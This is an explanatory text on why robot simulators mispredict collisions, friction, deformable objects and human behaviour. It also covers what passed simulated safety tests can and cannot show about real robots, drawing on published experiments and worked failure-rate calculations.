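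A real collision has a definite outcome, which depends on tiny deformations and on which contact comes first, even by a fraction of a millisecond. Robot sensors usually cannot resolve these details, and simulators commonly choose an order by a fixed rule. In *Modeling and Analysis of Non-unique Behaviors in Multiple Frictional Impacts*, Halm and Posa (2019) stress that nearly simultaneous impacts are common in robotics. For example, the heel and toe of a foot strike the ground almost together at every flat-footed step.

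Starting the simulated phone with a small random tilt can help, because one corner then hits first and the simulator produces different outcomes in different episodes. But when a 15 cm phone falls at 1 m/s and the time step is one millisecond, tilts of less than about 0.4° bring both corners down within the same step, and the outcome again depends on the solver's rule. Adding random noise to the result is a poor substitute, because if the phone can pivot left or right but the solver leaves it at rest, small variations around that result may produce neither pivot.

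Halm and Posa propose a model that generates a broad set of possible outcomes by varying the order in which the impacts act. This extends randomisation to the order of impacts, which ordinary parameter ranges leave out. They expect policies trained on such a model to be more reliable on real robots. However, some of the outcomes it generates may never occur, and a policy that prepares for all of them could become too cautious.

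Small differences also grow from one collision to the next. In a row of balls 5 cm across, with centres 55 cm apart, suppose the first rolls towards the second with an error of 0.01° in its direction. It hits slightly off centre, so the second ball leaves with an error about ten times as large. The third ball is off by about 1° and the fourth by about 10°, so the fourth misses the fifth. Even a simulator with perfect equations would need the first ball's direction to within a few thousandths of a degree to predict whether the fifth ball moves.

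This sensitivity harms domain randomisation less than it harms prediction. A policy doesn't have to predict which ball will move if it has trained on all the possibilities and can respond to each. The sensitivity does harm a policy that has learned a precise sequence of collisions, because that sequence will not recur.

### Friction that changes along the way

Yu, Bauza and colleagues (2016), in *More than a Million Ways to Be Pushed*, measured how far real friction departs from a constant coefficient. An industrial arm slid steel blocks over two hard plastics (ABS and Delrin), plywood and rubbery polyurethane. Friction varied from place to place on every surface, and most on polyurethane. It also changed as the blocks polished the surfaces. On polyurethane, friction was about one and a half times as high in some directions as in others, and the coefficient rose from about 0.3 at low speed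 to 1.0 at high speed.

They also repeated the same 15 cm push 2,000 times on each surface. The table gives the spread in the block's final position and the distance between its average final position and the one a standard model predicted. The distances are calculated from the published averages.

| Surface | Change in friction after 100 passes | Spread of final positions (standard deviation) | Error of the model's prediction |
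|---|---|---|---|
| ABS | −13.6% | 5.5 mm | 31 mm |
| Delrin | −22.2% | 3.4 mm | 47 mm |
| Plywood | −11.3% | 8.1 mm | 6 mm |
| Polyurethane | −2.3% | 11.7 mm | 13 mm |

The block moved most consistently on Delrin, where the model's predictions were least accurate. The error there is therefore mostly systematic, and randomising the surface's friction coefficient would not remove it. The model assumes that the block moves slowly and that friction is the same everywhere on the surface. Under those assumptions, doubling the coefficient doubles every friction force under the block but doesn't change its path, so the model predicts the same path on all four surfaces.

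The final positions on ABS formed at least three separate clusters, which Ma and Rodriguez (2018), in *Friction Variability in Planar Pushing Data*, traced to the block's starting orientation. Between pushes, the arm had dragged the block back to roughly the middle of the surface, which tended to leave it facing certain ways. Because friction also depended on direction, pushes that were identical relative to the block followed different paths. Once they accounted for starting orientation, the apparently random results were almost deterministic, apart from wear.

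An engineer who knows that friction can depend on direction can add this effect to the simulator and randomise it. Ma and Rodriguez nevertheless call the variability in friction "explainable but inevitable in practice". A robot entering an unfamiliar kitchen has no friction map of the worktop.

### Simulators compared with recorded impacts

Acosta and colleagues tested three simulators against 550 recorded tosses of a 10 cm acrylic cube onto a wooden table. They started each simulation from the recorded state and tuned friction, stiffness and damping to match the tosses as closely as possible. A tilt test had measured the real friction coefficient as 0.18.

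| Simulator | Average position error | Average rotation error | Best-fitting friction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drake | 13.5% of the cube's width | 16.5° | 0.10 |
| MuJoCo | 25.1% | 21.7° | 0.22 |
| Bullet | 14.9% | 16.5° | 0.36 |

Acosta and colleagues found that all three simulators reproduced the overall motion and that a wide range of stiffness values worked about equally well. They conclude that simulators are suitable for designing and testing controllers for tasks with many impacts, and that engineers need not measure contact parameters in great detail.

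The best-fitting friction value differs between simulators by a factor of more than three, probably because it compensates for other errors in each contact model. A range of 25% either side of the measured 0.18 would exclude the best value for both Drake and Bullet. An engineer who measures friction carefully and randomises narrowly around the result may therefore do worse than one who uses a wide range.

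The averages also hide a few large errors. In some tosses, the simulated cube slid where the real one bounced and came to rest on a different face. Acosta and colleagues found no property that reliably identified the tosses that all the simulators predicted poorly, though many involved an edge or corner striking the table with friction. They found no parameter change that further reduced MuJoCo's average error.

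They also compared Drake and MuJoCo with 22 real jumps by Cassie, a two-legged robot, over the 50 milliseconds around landing. Both simulators predicted the body's vertical speed well, but when Cassie landed on the backs of its feet, the simulated robots twisted much more than the real one. The simulated feet touched the ground at points, so they could not resist twisting as a real foot can by touching over an area. If that explanation is right, the error is structural, and wider friction ranges would not have removed it.

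Real robots also vibrate when they hit something. *Impact-Aware Robotic Manipulation* (2024) reports post-impact oscillations that the rigid model does not include, so the speed measured just after a collision cannot be compared directly with the predicted speed.

The cube tosses and the pushes each involved one loose object, and Cassie landed on fixed ground. These tests show how well simulators handle the simplest cases. Errors are likely to be larger when several loose objects strike one another. Simulators built for speed may also be less accurate. Isaac Gym, which runs thousands of simulated robots on a graphics processor, matched the cube tosses poorly in 2021 because users could not adjust its contact softness, so Acosta and colleagues left it out. Its successors may allow that adjustment.

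### Cables and cloth

A cable or a cloth can touch itself as well as other things. If a simulator represents a cable as 50 short rigid links, the cable has 1,176 pairs of non-neighbouring links, and any of these pairs may touch when it coils. A sheet of cloth has far more pairs.

A real cable that has spent months on a reel keeps some of its curl, and a creased cloth folds more easily along the crease. A simulator that treats both as perfectly elastic produces neither effect, even if it varies their stiffness in every episode. Engineers can model curl and creases once they think of them, but this takes extra computing time.

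Aljalbout and colleagues (2026) still list deformation and contact among the open problems in transferring policies to real robots, and warn that a policy trained on rigid objects may behave unexpectedly with soft ones. They also cite policies that transferred to real robots for assembly and for rearranging objects on a table, so a simulator can be good enough for a contact-heavy task even if it predicts individual contacts badly.

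### When the exact sequence does not matter

The strongest evidence that such predictions are often unnecessary comes from robots that use feedback as they move. The arm in the pushing measurements followed a fixed path without correcting it, whereas the arm that pushed a puck with a bag of crisps underneath acted about 25 times a second. At the 20 mm/s used in the repeated pushes, such a policy would observe the object again after every 0.8 mm. It doesn't have to predict where a 15 cm push will end, because it can correct small errors before they add up. Similarly, OpenAI's robot hand turned a block through dozens of changes of grip without having to reproduce a particular series of finger contacts.

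Soft hardware reduces the force that an error produces. If a surface is 2 mm closer than a robot expects, and the arm holds its position with a stiffness of 20,000 newtons per metre, the arm presses on the surface with 40 newtons. With foam fingertips of 1,000 newtons per metre, the force is about 2 newtons, which would damage few objects and gives the robot time to detect the contact. A soft finger also moulds around an object, so it matters less which point touches first.

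In *Contact-Anchored Policies*, Cui, Rayyan and colleagues (2026) combined visual feedback with flexible, foam-padded fingers. They trained on about 23 hours of human demonstrations with a hand-held version of the gripper. In 250 trials with 25 new objects in five new places, the robot picked up the object on the first attempt 83% of the time. Success rose to 90% when a vision-language model checked each result and allowed up to ten retries. Retries also raised the success rate for opening doors and drawers from 81% to 91%.

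These policies learned from real demonstrations, so their success does not show that simulated contact transfers. The tests also did not isolate the effect of the soft fingers. They do show the benefits and limits of retrying. If each attempt had an independent 83% chance of success and the robot always recognised failure, one retry would be enough to raise the success rate to 97%. Most of the remaining failures occurred because the checking model classified a failed attempt as a success.

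Cui and colleagues also tested picking in MuJoCo, where the policy succeeded 80% of the time with a simulated gripper. Real success rates ranged from 70% to 90%, depending on the robot and whether it could retry. The objects and conditions differed, so the agreement may be partly luck, but it suggests that even a simulator with approximate contact can roughly predict how often a simple grasp will work.

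Touch sensors should help most where a camera cannot see, for example when a finger covers the object or a plug is inside its socket. *Physical AI* points out that even a clear image can leave it uncertain whether two things are touching. But touch is harder to simulate than sight. A policy that learns from simulated forces will also learn from forces that the solver adds with no effect on motion, which a real touch sensor will not measure.

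Feedback can make the exact contact sequence irrelevant when errors develop slowly and the robot can detect and undo them. Pushing a box, picking up a firm object and opening a drawer usually meet these conditions. Insertion meets them if the robot presses gently and can withdraw the part. Landing does not, because a robot that makes 25 decisions a second can make only one or two in the 50 milliseconds around impact. It has to rely on its springs, its faster control loops and what it prepared before impact.

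Errors in clutter may or may not be recoverable. A robot that knocks over an empty carton can usually pick it up again. But if a plate leans against a glass near the edge of a table, pulling out the plate may knock the glass off. The glass falls 75 cm to the floor in 0.4 seconds. The policy can output about ten actions in that time, but none is likely to save the glass.

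## People in a shared workspace

Someone at a table might grab for a falling glass and put a hand where the gripper is about to move. Plates and glasses behave the same way whatever the robot has learned, but people watch the robot, form expectations about it and change what they do. A simulator for shared workspaces therefore needs to model human behaviour as well as physics.

### How simulators represent people

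The body is the easier part of a person to simulate. *VLM-Guided Contact Retargeting and Generative Partner Modeling for Humanoid-Human Interaction* (2026) gives each simulated person two bodies. The simulator uses one, made of capsules (cylinders with rounded ends), to calculate contact forces. The other is a realistic body surface used only for the humanoid's depth camera, because a person made of capsules looks nothing like a real one. According to the paper, these realistic depth images made zero-shot transfer to the real robot possible.

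Movement is harder to model. The simplest approach is to replay human motions. *Modeling Dynamic Hand-Object Interactions with Applications to Human-Robot Handovers* (2025) tests a robot that takes objects from people in the 1,000 scenes of the benchmark *HandoverSim* (2022), each of which replays a different human motion. A replayed hand looks natural, but it can't respond to what the robot does.

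A script can give a simulated worker simple responses, such as stepping aside if the robot comes within a metre. Generative models can produce movements or plans that nobody scripted or recorded. *HRIBench* (2026), a benchmark for human-robot collaboration, generates its human motion this way. *PACT* (2026) builds ten simulated people from personality profiles for household tasks, and compares their intended daily activities with those of real participants over several days.

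A second simulated robot can also stand in for the person. In *MATE* (2026), a humanoid learned to fetch a bottle that another simulated humanoid had put down. It succeeded in nine of ten simulated trials, and in seven of ten real trials in which a person placed the bottle at varying positions and times. Ten trials are too few to tell whether the real robot did worse. The partner only has to put the bottle down before the humanoid fetches it, so the simulated partner doesn't have to behave much like a person.

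### What varies and what stays fixed

Engineers can randomise anything about a simulated person that the program stores as a number, such as height, walking speed, the path of a hand or the moment it starts to move. *GenPHRI* (2026) trained a policy to scratch people's forearms using 1,000 simulated demonstrations across 100 different bodies. The policy completed 79% of its target on average with real people who kept still, and 63% when they moved their arms, which it had not trained for.

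Varying one number can sometimes protect a policy far outside the range that training covered. In *HABIT*, Song, Jeong and colleagues (2026) trained two-armed robots on demonstrations recorded with a person present. In an early version, the person pointed at an object immediately after the instruction, and the trained policy began to move before it saw the gesture. The team then varied the pause before the gesture, using pauses of up to 30 seconds. The new policy waited for the gesture even when it came four minutes later. The demonstrations were real, not simulated, but the principle is the one Jakobi used. Varying the pause made the time since the instruction useless as a cue, so the policy had to rely on the gesture.

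The same project shows that including people in the training data is not enough to teach a policy to avoid them. At first, the operators held the robot's arms still when someone reached into the workspace, and the trained policy often collided with people. Once the operators pulled the arms back instead, the policy learned to move out of the way.

Other aspects of behaviour stay fixed because the model has no parameter for them. In a handover simulation, the person's task is to hand over the object. Changing the speed or height won't make that person answer a phone while still holding it, give it to a colleague, or lean on the robot to tie a shoelace. Two people might also lift a table over the robot, each assuming that the other is watching the robot. Song and colleagues recorded 164 hours of interaction across 60 tasks, but always with one person at a time and only ten people in total.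 *HRIBench* warns that simulated people cannot capture the full variability and ambiguity of real behaviour, and that nobody should treat the benchmark as a real-world safety evaluation.

Engineers can turn some of these fixed aspects into parameters once they think of them. Santjoko, Cinun and colleagues (2026) did this in *Learning When to Adapt* by varying whether people make way for a robot. Their simulated robot crosses a room 12 metres square among 20 pedestrians. Some pedestrians steer around the robot, while others avoid only one another. The table compares four policies, each run 1,250 times in each kind of crowd. Path lengths include successful runs only.

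| Training | Collisions when everyone yields | Path length when everyone yields | Collisions when nobody yields |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yielding crowds | 0.8% | 10.7 m | 40.5% |
| Unyielding crowds | 0.0% | 16.2 m | 2.8% |
| Five kinds of crowd | 0.2% | 13.9 m | 7.8% |
| Adjusts to estimated yielding | 0.7% | 11.0 m | 4.5% |

The first policy had learned to rely on pedestrians making way, and collided in two runs out of five when they didn't. Training on five kinds of crowd, including mixed and changing ones, prevented most of those collisions. But because this training averaged over the crowds, the randomised policy took longer paths than necessary among people who yielded, and still collided more often than the cautious policy among people who did not.

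The fourth policy does better by estimating, from each pedestrian's recent movements, whether that person is reacting to the robot. It then moves more boldly or cautiously depending on who is nearby. The estimates were right 85% of the time in simulation. On recordings of real people, the balanced accuracy was 73%, compared with 50% for guessing. Santjoko and colleagues also ran the policy on a real wheeled robot among three simulated pedestrians. It succeeded in all 30 trials, while the policy trained on yielding crowds succeeded in 23. But they told the robot which pedestrians would yield, so the trials didn't test its estimates.

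In one of the five kinds of crowd, pedestrians switch between yielding and not yielding at random. Real people are more likely to switch for a reason, which may be how the robot behaves. Someone who notices that the robot always stops may no longer make way for it.

### Behaviour that depends on the policy

Write h for everything a person does during an episode and J(π, ξ, h) for the policy's return in a world with physical parameters ξ and behaviour h. Training then looks for the policy that maximises

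E over ξ∼μ and h∼P_sim of J(π, ξ, h),

where P_sim is the distribution of behaviour that the human model produces. On the real robot, h comes from P(h | π), the distribution of what people do around a robot that runs policy π. A box doesn't get heavier because a robot has learned to lift it, so engineers can measure boxes before they train the policy. They cannot measure P(h | π) in advance, because π doesn't exist until training ends. They can observe people around an earlier policy, but those people are responding to a different robot.

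People react to a robot within seconds in some cases, as when a pedestrian steps aside for an approaching robot. A simulator can include these reactions if its human model responds to the robot's movements. People also learn over days and weeks what a robot usually does, and a simulator that starts every episode with a new person leaves this learning out.

In an invented example, an arm places parts in a tray and a worker takes them out. The arm slows at a constant rate from 1 m/s to a stop over its last half second. When the engineers recorded workers for the simulator, everyone waited for the arm to stop, so the simulated workers start reaching 0 to 0.5 seconds after it stops. Their hands start 70 cm from the tray and move at up to 2 m/s.

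After a few weeks, the real workers have learned that the arm always stops soon after it starts to brake. They now start reaching 0.2 seconds after the braking begins, 0.3 seconds before the arm stops. At 2 m/s, a worker's hand covers 60 cm in those 0.3 seconds. When the arm stops, the hand is 10 cm from the tray, 60 cm closer than in any simulated run.

The worker is still safe if the arm stops on time, but only by 0.05 seconds. Suppose the engineers notice this and retrain the policy to brake more gently, over 0.8 seconds instead of 0.5. The workers still reach in 0.2 seconds after braking begins.

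| | Start of the reach | Hand's distance from the tray when the arm stops | Hand's arrival at the tray |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earliest simulated worker | As the arm stops | 70 cm | 0.35 s after the stop |
| Experienced worker | 0.3 s before the stop | 10 cm | 0.05 s after the stop |
| Experienced worker, gentler braking | 0.6 s before the stop | 0 cm | 0.25 s before the stop |

In the last row, the worker's hand arrives while the arm is still 4 cm away and moving at about 0.3 m/s. The gentler policy would have been safer around the simulated workers, who wait for the arm to stop, but it gives experienced workers an earlier signal to reach in.

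An engineer who thinks of workers reaching in early can add this to the simulator, and a policy that has learned to stop for a hand at any moment may avoid contact even if the simulator left this out. But each retrained policy moves a little differently, and people adapt to the difference. Ranges widened to match recordings of workers around the old policy may therefore not fit how they behave around the new one.

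*Self-Evolving AI for Humanoids* (2026), a survey of robots that continue to learn after deployment, lists changes in people's moods and requirements among the reasons a robot may meet conditions it did not train for. It calls training on a wide range of conditions in advance the "absorb-a-distribution" approach. In a shared workspace, people react to what the robot does, so the distribution of conditions depends partly on the policy being trained.

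### Alternating between simulation and real play

In *i-Sim2Real*, Abeyruwan, Graesser and colleagues (2022) found a way around this problem when they trained a robot arm at Google to keep table tennis rallies with people going for as long as possible. To simulate a human player, they needed to know how people return the robot's shots, but people could return its shots only once it could play.

1. Record a player hitting balls across the table with no robot there, and build a simple model of those shots.
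2. Train a policy in simulation to return balls drawn from the model.
3. Continue training on the real robot while the player rallies with it.
4. Add the player's new shots to the recordings, update the model and return to step 2.

The human model consists of 16 numbers that set the lowest and highest values for the ball's starting position, its starting velocity and where it lands on the robot's side. The simulator draws each shot uniformly and independently from those ranges, so this is domain randomisation applied to a person's shots.

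The team repeated the cycle of simulated and real training three times with each of five non-professional players. The ranges changed a great deal after the first real games and much less after the second, so the process seemed to converge for this task. The robot's rallies averaged 22 successive hits, and the longest was 150.

The comparison policies trained in simulation only once, on the shots recorded without a robot, and then had as much real practice in total as the policies trained with the alternating method. Rallies with the alternating method were about 70% longer for the two beginners and 175% longer for the two intermediate players. The average gain over all five players was only about 9%, because the one advanced player did far better with the comparison policy.

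In another comparison, the team trained new policies in simulation using a human model from late in the process, then gave them only 35% of the real practice. With beginner and intermediate players, these policies did about as well as the alternating ones, so most of the benefit seems to have come from a better model of the player rather than from repeated training.

The advanced player's results show how a person and a policy can change each other's behaviour. The robot had learned to return the ball fast and with topspin. The player answered with even faster topspin, and the robot then tended to hit the ball over the far end of the table. Abeyruwan and colleagues had left spin out of their human model because their cameras could not measure it well. They suggest this as a possible explanation but say they cannot fully account for the result.

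The alternating policies also adapted better to new partners. When people played with policies that had trained with someone else, the alternating policies kept about 70% of their performance on average, compared with 30% for policies trained by the simpler method. Abeyruwan and colleagues think the wider range of shots in training was responsible. The evidence is limited because four of the five players co-authored the paper, and each player needed about 20 hours, which left no time to repeat the training.

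A factory could use the same method, but people would have to work beside a robot running each unfinished policy to produce the data for the next one. That is acceptable when the worst outcome is a lost rally. If the robot had a heavy arm, the engineers would have to slow it down or keep people at a distance, and people may behave differently around a slow or distant robot.

### Handing objects over

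Some of the best comparisons between simulated and real people come from handovers. *HandoverSim* found that scores on its benchmark correlated with the results of a real-world user study. In *Modeling Dynamic Hand-Object Interactions with Applications to Human-Robot Handovers*, a policy trained with moving hands adjusts to a moving person, while an earlier method goes straight for the object and collides.

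Robots tend to succeed less often when people are less helpful. In *GenH2R* (2024), six people handed five objects to a robot that had learned from simulated handovers. It succeeded in 90% of attempts when they avoided quick movements and in 70% when they moved further and faster. *MobileH2R* (2025) trained a mobile robot entirely on synthetic data. The robot took the object in 24 of 30 attempts when people simply held it out, and in 19 of 30 when they sat down, went downstairs or deliberately made things difficult. Thirty attempts are too few to establish that difference on their own, but both studies found a drop, and the older methods they used for comparison also did worse in the harder setting.

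Such percentages depend heavily on the test. The *GenH2R* method scored 90% in its own simple test, but a reproduced version completed only 12 of 30 simple handovers in the *MobileH2R* trials, which used a different robot and different objects.

*R2HandoverSim* (Zhang, Dhafer and colleagues, 2026) studies the opposite direction, in which a robot gives an object to a person. The simulated person is a single hand that never moves. The researchers tested four methods for choosing how to hold and present the object, first in simulation and then with 30 people, who each received five objects from each method. The participants rated how safe they felt from 1 to 5.

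| Method | Success in simulation | Success with people | Failures from touching the simulated hand | Average safety rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intent-Handover | 67.9% | 73.3% | 6.3% | 3.7 |
| Contact-Handover | 66.2% | 56.7% | 3.6% | 2.4 |
| FC-Handover | 59.6% | 63.3% | 6.6% | 2.9 |
| Handover-VA | 51.9% | 60.0% | 10.2% | 2.8 |

The best method in simulation was also the best with real people, but Contact-Handover, which ranked second in simulation, came last with them. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to sensor noise, which led the gripper to cover the part of the object that the person wanted to take. Contact-Handover also had the fewest failures from touching the simulated hand, yet people felt least safe with it. Feeling unsafe doesn't prove that the method was dangerous, but the ratings show that avoiding a motionless hand is only part of what matters to people. Sárosi (2025),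 in *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life*, reviewed 121 studies and found that work on the social side of safety treats trust and perceived safety as part of it.

The other three methods did better with people than in simulation. Zhang and colleagues credit this partly to the participants, who turned their wrists and changed their approach to suit the way the robot held the object. Such adaptation can narrow the performance gap, but it can also hide a weakness in the policy, because someone who is tired, distracted or carrying a child may not make the same effort.

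Some shared tasks need only a crude model of the person. In *Efficient and Compliant Control Framework for Versatile Human-Humanoid Collaborative Transportation* (2025), a person and a humanoid carry a box together. The team made the simulation more realistic by adding joint friction, sensor noise and command delays. They also varied the stiffness and other properties of the simulated humanoid's springs. The controllers then needed only minimal tuning on the real robot. When both partners hold the same box, the robot can sense what the person is doing from the forces transmitted through the box.

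### Searching for dangerous behaviour

Random sampling may never produce the one sequence of actions that puts a worker in front of a moving arm. Defenders of simulation can reply that engineers should search for such sequences deliberately. Huck, Ledermann and Kröger (2021) tried this in *Testing Robot System Safety by creating Hazardous Human Worker Behavior in Simulation*, using a simulated factory cell where a worker brings parts to a robot arm and a driverless vehicle takes them away.

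The simulated worker has four actions: walking to the other station, picking up a part, waiting and putting the part down. A normal cycle has six steps, which gives 4⁶ = 4,096 sequences. Only 266 of these are possible, because the worker can't put down a part without first picking it up. The walking speed and the two coordinates of the part's final position describe how the worker carries out a sequence.

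The search gives every moment of a simulation a risk score r. When the robot moves below a set speed limit, r is 0. When it moves faster than the limit without touching the worker, r is e^(−d), where d is the distance between them, so the score rises towards 1 as they get closer. When it hits the worker at such a speed, r is 1 plus the collision force divided by the permitted force. The team counted any sequence with a score above 1.7 as hazardous, meaning such a collision exceeded 70% of the permitted force.

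The search first simulates sequences at normal speed and placement, starting with those closest to the normal cycle. It then adjusts the three numbers in the riskiest sequences to raise the score further. The team had deliberately built safety flaws into the cell. With 500 simulations, the search found an average of 34 hazardous sequences, compared with 26.7 for random sampling. In one, the worker's hand hit the robot arm after putting down a part, and in another, the vehicle hit the worker. With 300 simulations, the search did no better than random sampling (16.9 against 17.2), although the hazards it found were closer to normal behaviour and so perhaps more likely to happen.

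This is a useful way to find mistakes before a cell opens. Engineers might not have thought of all those sequences, so the search can reveal unconceived failure modes that arise from familiar actions in an unfamiliar order. But it looks for

the maximum over h in B of r(h),

where B is the set of behaviours that the human model can express, and it cannot find anything outside B. Huck and colleagues say so themselves. Their method can find violations but cannot guarantee safety, and their worker cannot stray from the usual walking path. Their risk score also assumes exactly one worker. Nobody in this simulation can sit on the vehicle, because sitting is not one of the four actions. Adding actions helps, but with ten actions and ten steps there are already ten billion sequences before the impossible ones drop out.

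*Robots that Learn to Safely Influence via Prediction-Informed Reach-Avoid Dynamic Games* (2024) tests a robot policy, SLIDE, on simulated human behaviour outside the set used in training. SLIDE tries to influence which object a person reaches for while avoiding a collision. During training, a simulated opponent could choose any behaviour that a prediction model rated as sufficiently likely. SLIDE did about as well as usual with a simulated person who ignored its influence, but it collided more often with one who always went for the object the robot seemed to be heading for. Training against the worst of the likely behaviours had not prepared it for behaviour that the model rated as unlikely.

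An engineer can avoid predicting people by letting the simulated hand move anywhere at any speed up to a limit. A limit of 2 m/s would cover the workers who learned to reach in early. But the arm would then have to be very cautious. If it needs 0.3 seconds to stop, it has to start braking whenever a hand comes within 60 cm, plus the distance the arm itself covers while braking. On a bench a metre wide, the arm would be stopped for much of the day.

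Even this search covers only where the hand can go, and people can also change what the robot senses. In the cell that Huck and colleagues simulated, a floor mat detects the worker's arrival, and the arm then moves towards the new part. A heavy toolbox left on the mat might set the arm moving at the wrong time, but the search can't test this because the simulated worker has no toolbox.

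## What a passed simulation test says about the real robot

A toolbox on a floor mat could cause an accident in a robot cell that had passed every simulated test. How much such a failure matters depends on what the test was for. Engineers use simulation to choose between policies, to estimate how often a policy will succeed, and to show that it will rarely do serious harm, and a simulator can be good enough for one of these purposes but nearly useless for another.

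Choosing a policy only requires the simulator to rank the candidates correctly. If two policies succeed in 80% and 60% of real attempts, a simulator that gives them 50% and 30% still ranks them correctly. But the same simulator would mislead someone deciding whether the better policy was reliable enough for a warehouse. Even a simulator that got both rates right to within a percentage point could miss a failure that injures someone once in 2,000 attempts, because that failure changes the success rate by only a twentieth of a point.

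### Testing in the worlds used for training

The simplest simulated test draws new worlds from the distribution μ that the engineers used for training. This exposes a policy that has memorised its training worlds. But the new worlds have the same equations as the old ones, so the test cannot show whether the policy copes with an effect that those equations leave out. A policy may also have learned to exploit an error in the simulator, as Jakobi's light-seeking robot exploited simulated noise, and it will still score well when tested in the same simulator.

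A test in the training simulator can catch the result of an unlucky training run, but not an error in the simulator itself. Alderson and Doyle (2010), in *Contrasting Views of Complexity and Their Implications For Network-Centric Infrastructures*, describe a similar problem on the first flight of the Ariane 5 rocket. A software error crashed the main flight computer, and control passed to the backup, which had crashed moments earlier for the same reason. The backup protected the rocket if one computer broke, but not if both had the same error.

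The same paper warns that simulation and prototyping tools have made it "relatively easy to demonstrate almost anything, provided that conditions are made sufficiently idealized". Its subject is large technical networks, not robots. Randomised conditions are less ideal than fixed ones, but only in the respects that engineers chose to vary. Alderson and Doyle define a property of a system as robust if it stays the same under a stated set of perturbations. By that definition, anyone who calls a policy robust must state which perturbations it is robust to. A passed randomised test shows that the policy keeps working as masses, friction and delays vary within their ranges.

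They also argue that the mechanisms that make a system robust to one disturbance often make it fragile to another. A small example is the policy that learned to overcome lost motion by pushing harder, and then pushed harder on a jammed part.

A second simulator makes a better test because it does not share all the errors of the first. The car policies trained by As and colleagues failed in a test simulator that included tyre forces missing from the training simulator. But most simulators treat bodies as rigid, so switching between them leaves that assumption untested. Like the first simulator, the second contains only effects that somebody thought of.

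### A million runs without a failure

If a policy fails with probability p in each of n independent runs, the chance of no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p at which this chance drops to 5%. This bound is close to 3/n for large n, so it is about 3 in a million after a million runs without a failure.

The table gives the bound for several numbers of trials, and the person-hours those trials would take on a real robot. *GigaWorld-1* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites 100 person-hours for 2,500 real-world trials of OpenVLA, a large robot policy, so the table assumes 2.4 minutes per trial.

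| Trials without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Work on a real robot |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 1.2 hours |
| 60 | 4.9% | 2.4 hours |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 40 hours |
| 6,000 | 0.05% | 240 hours |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0003% | 40,000 hours |

When the trials are simulated, the bound applies to worlds drawn from μ and to nothing else. The real failure rate can be split into two parts:

p_real = (1 − q)·p₀ + q·p₁.

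Here q is the share of real operation in which some effect missing from the simulator occurs, p₁ is the failure rate during that share, and p₀ is the failure rate the rest of the time. Simulated runs can at best bound p₀, and even that is optimistic, because engineers choose μ to train the policy well rather than to match how often each condition occurs in reality.

Suppose the missing effect is present in 0.1% of tasks and causes a failure in half of those. The real failure rate is then at least 0.001 × 0.5, or 5 in 10,000, which is about 170 times the simulated bound. A robot that does 200 tasks a day would fail in this way about once every ten days. Someone who applied the simulated bound to the real robot would expect at most one failure in four and a half years.

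More simulation does not reveal the mistake. A billion simulated runs without a failure would lower the bound on the failure rate to 3 in a billion, but the robot's real rate would stay the same, so the bound would be about 170,000 times too low.

These numbers are invented, and nobody knows q for an actual robot. It may be much smaller, and random disturbances in training may have prepared the policy for the effect. If they reduce p₁ from one half to one in twenty, the real rate falls to 5 in 100,000, which is a tenfold improvement but still about 17 times the simulated bound. The simulated test would show neither this improvement nor the original danger.

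Real trials can reveal the effect if it occurs where the trials take place. About 6,000 trials without a failure would show, with 95% confidence, that the real failure rate is below 5 in 10,000. Those trials would take 240 hours, which a company with several robots can manage. Confirming a rate below 3 in a million would take 40,000 hours, or about 20 years of one person's work, and some of the failures might injure the people running the trials.

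Most research uses far fewer real trials than either number. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2025) puts the usual number at 20 to 40. In 30 trials, an effect present in 0.1% of operation has a 3% chance of occurring at least once.

### Searching for failures on purpose

Random draws find rare failures inefficiently, so engineers also search for them. In an adversarial search, an optimiser adjusts the simulated world to make the policy perform as badly as possible. Huck and colleagues searched through a factory worker's actions in this way. An adversarial search can find a dangerous case in a few hundred runs, but it does not estimate how often that case will arise.

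Importance sampling can do that. It draws worlds from a second distribution ν, which favours dangerous conditions, and gives each failure a weight to correct for this:

estimated failure rate = (1/n) · Σ μ(ξᵢ)/ν(ξᵢ), summed over the runs that failed.

If the robot hand drops an object only under a combination of conditions that μ produces once in 8,000 draws, 10,000 ordinary runs will contain 1.25 drops on average and have a 29% chance of containing none. If ν puts half of its runs in those conditions, about 5,000 of 10,000 runs fail. Each failure has a weight of (1/8,000) ÷ (1/2), or 1/4,000, so the estimated failure rate under μ is 5,000 ÷ 4,000 ÷ 10,000, or 1 in 8,000, with a statistical error of about 1%. Engineers don't know these conditions beforehand, but a program can approach them in stages by keeping the runs that came closest to failing, drawing new simulated worlds near them and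 repeating.

Badithela and colleagues note that researchers have used importance sampling to make statistical claims about the safety of a self-driving policy. They add that the real distribution of conditions is difficult to model, and that errors in modelling it can bias the guarantees.

Both methods search only the worlds that the simulator can produce. An adversary that controls the gain of the simulated motor from the earlier example would choose 0.5, the weakest value in the range. Even at that gain, the simulated motor meets the 1 mm tolerance, so the search would find no failure, but the real motor stops 2.5 mm away.

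A broader search, in which the adversary could also add a constant push of up to 2 mm, would reveal that the policy stops 2.5 mm short. The engineers would then know about a real weakness, but not its cause. Disturbances that don't represent a particular cause can therefore improve a stress test, just as they can improve training. But the search would not measure how often real motors lose motion, and it would not reveal that a part can tilt and jam if the simulator always keeps the part level.

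Failures that do appear in simulation are often worth acting on. Cui and colleagues sorted the simulated failures of their grasping policy by type and found that one version often failed to lift objects high enough. This led them to training recordings in which the gripper hardly moved after closing. They filtered out those moments, and the next version succeeded more often both in simulation and on the robot.

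### How well simulated scores predict real ones

Researchers usually study this question by running several policies both in simulation and on a real robot and comparing the two sets of success rates. The common measure is Pearson's correlation coefficient r, which is 1 when the pairs of rates lie on a rising straight line and 0 when they have no linear relationship.

In *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation*, Wang, Syed and colleagues (2026) compared policies' scores on a real two-armed robot with their scores in a simulator trained on video of that robot. They tested four kinds of policy, at several stages of training, on four tasks: pushing a T-shaped block into position, threading a rope through clips, putting a mug on a plate and sweeping a pile into a tray. Each policy started from the same 20 arrangements in the simulator and on the robot. The simulated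 and real scores were strongly correlated for all four tasks, although the simulated scores tended to be slightly too high for every task except pushing the block. The 20 arrangements came from the distribution that the simulator had trained on, so the result provides little evidence about unfamiliar ones.

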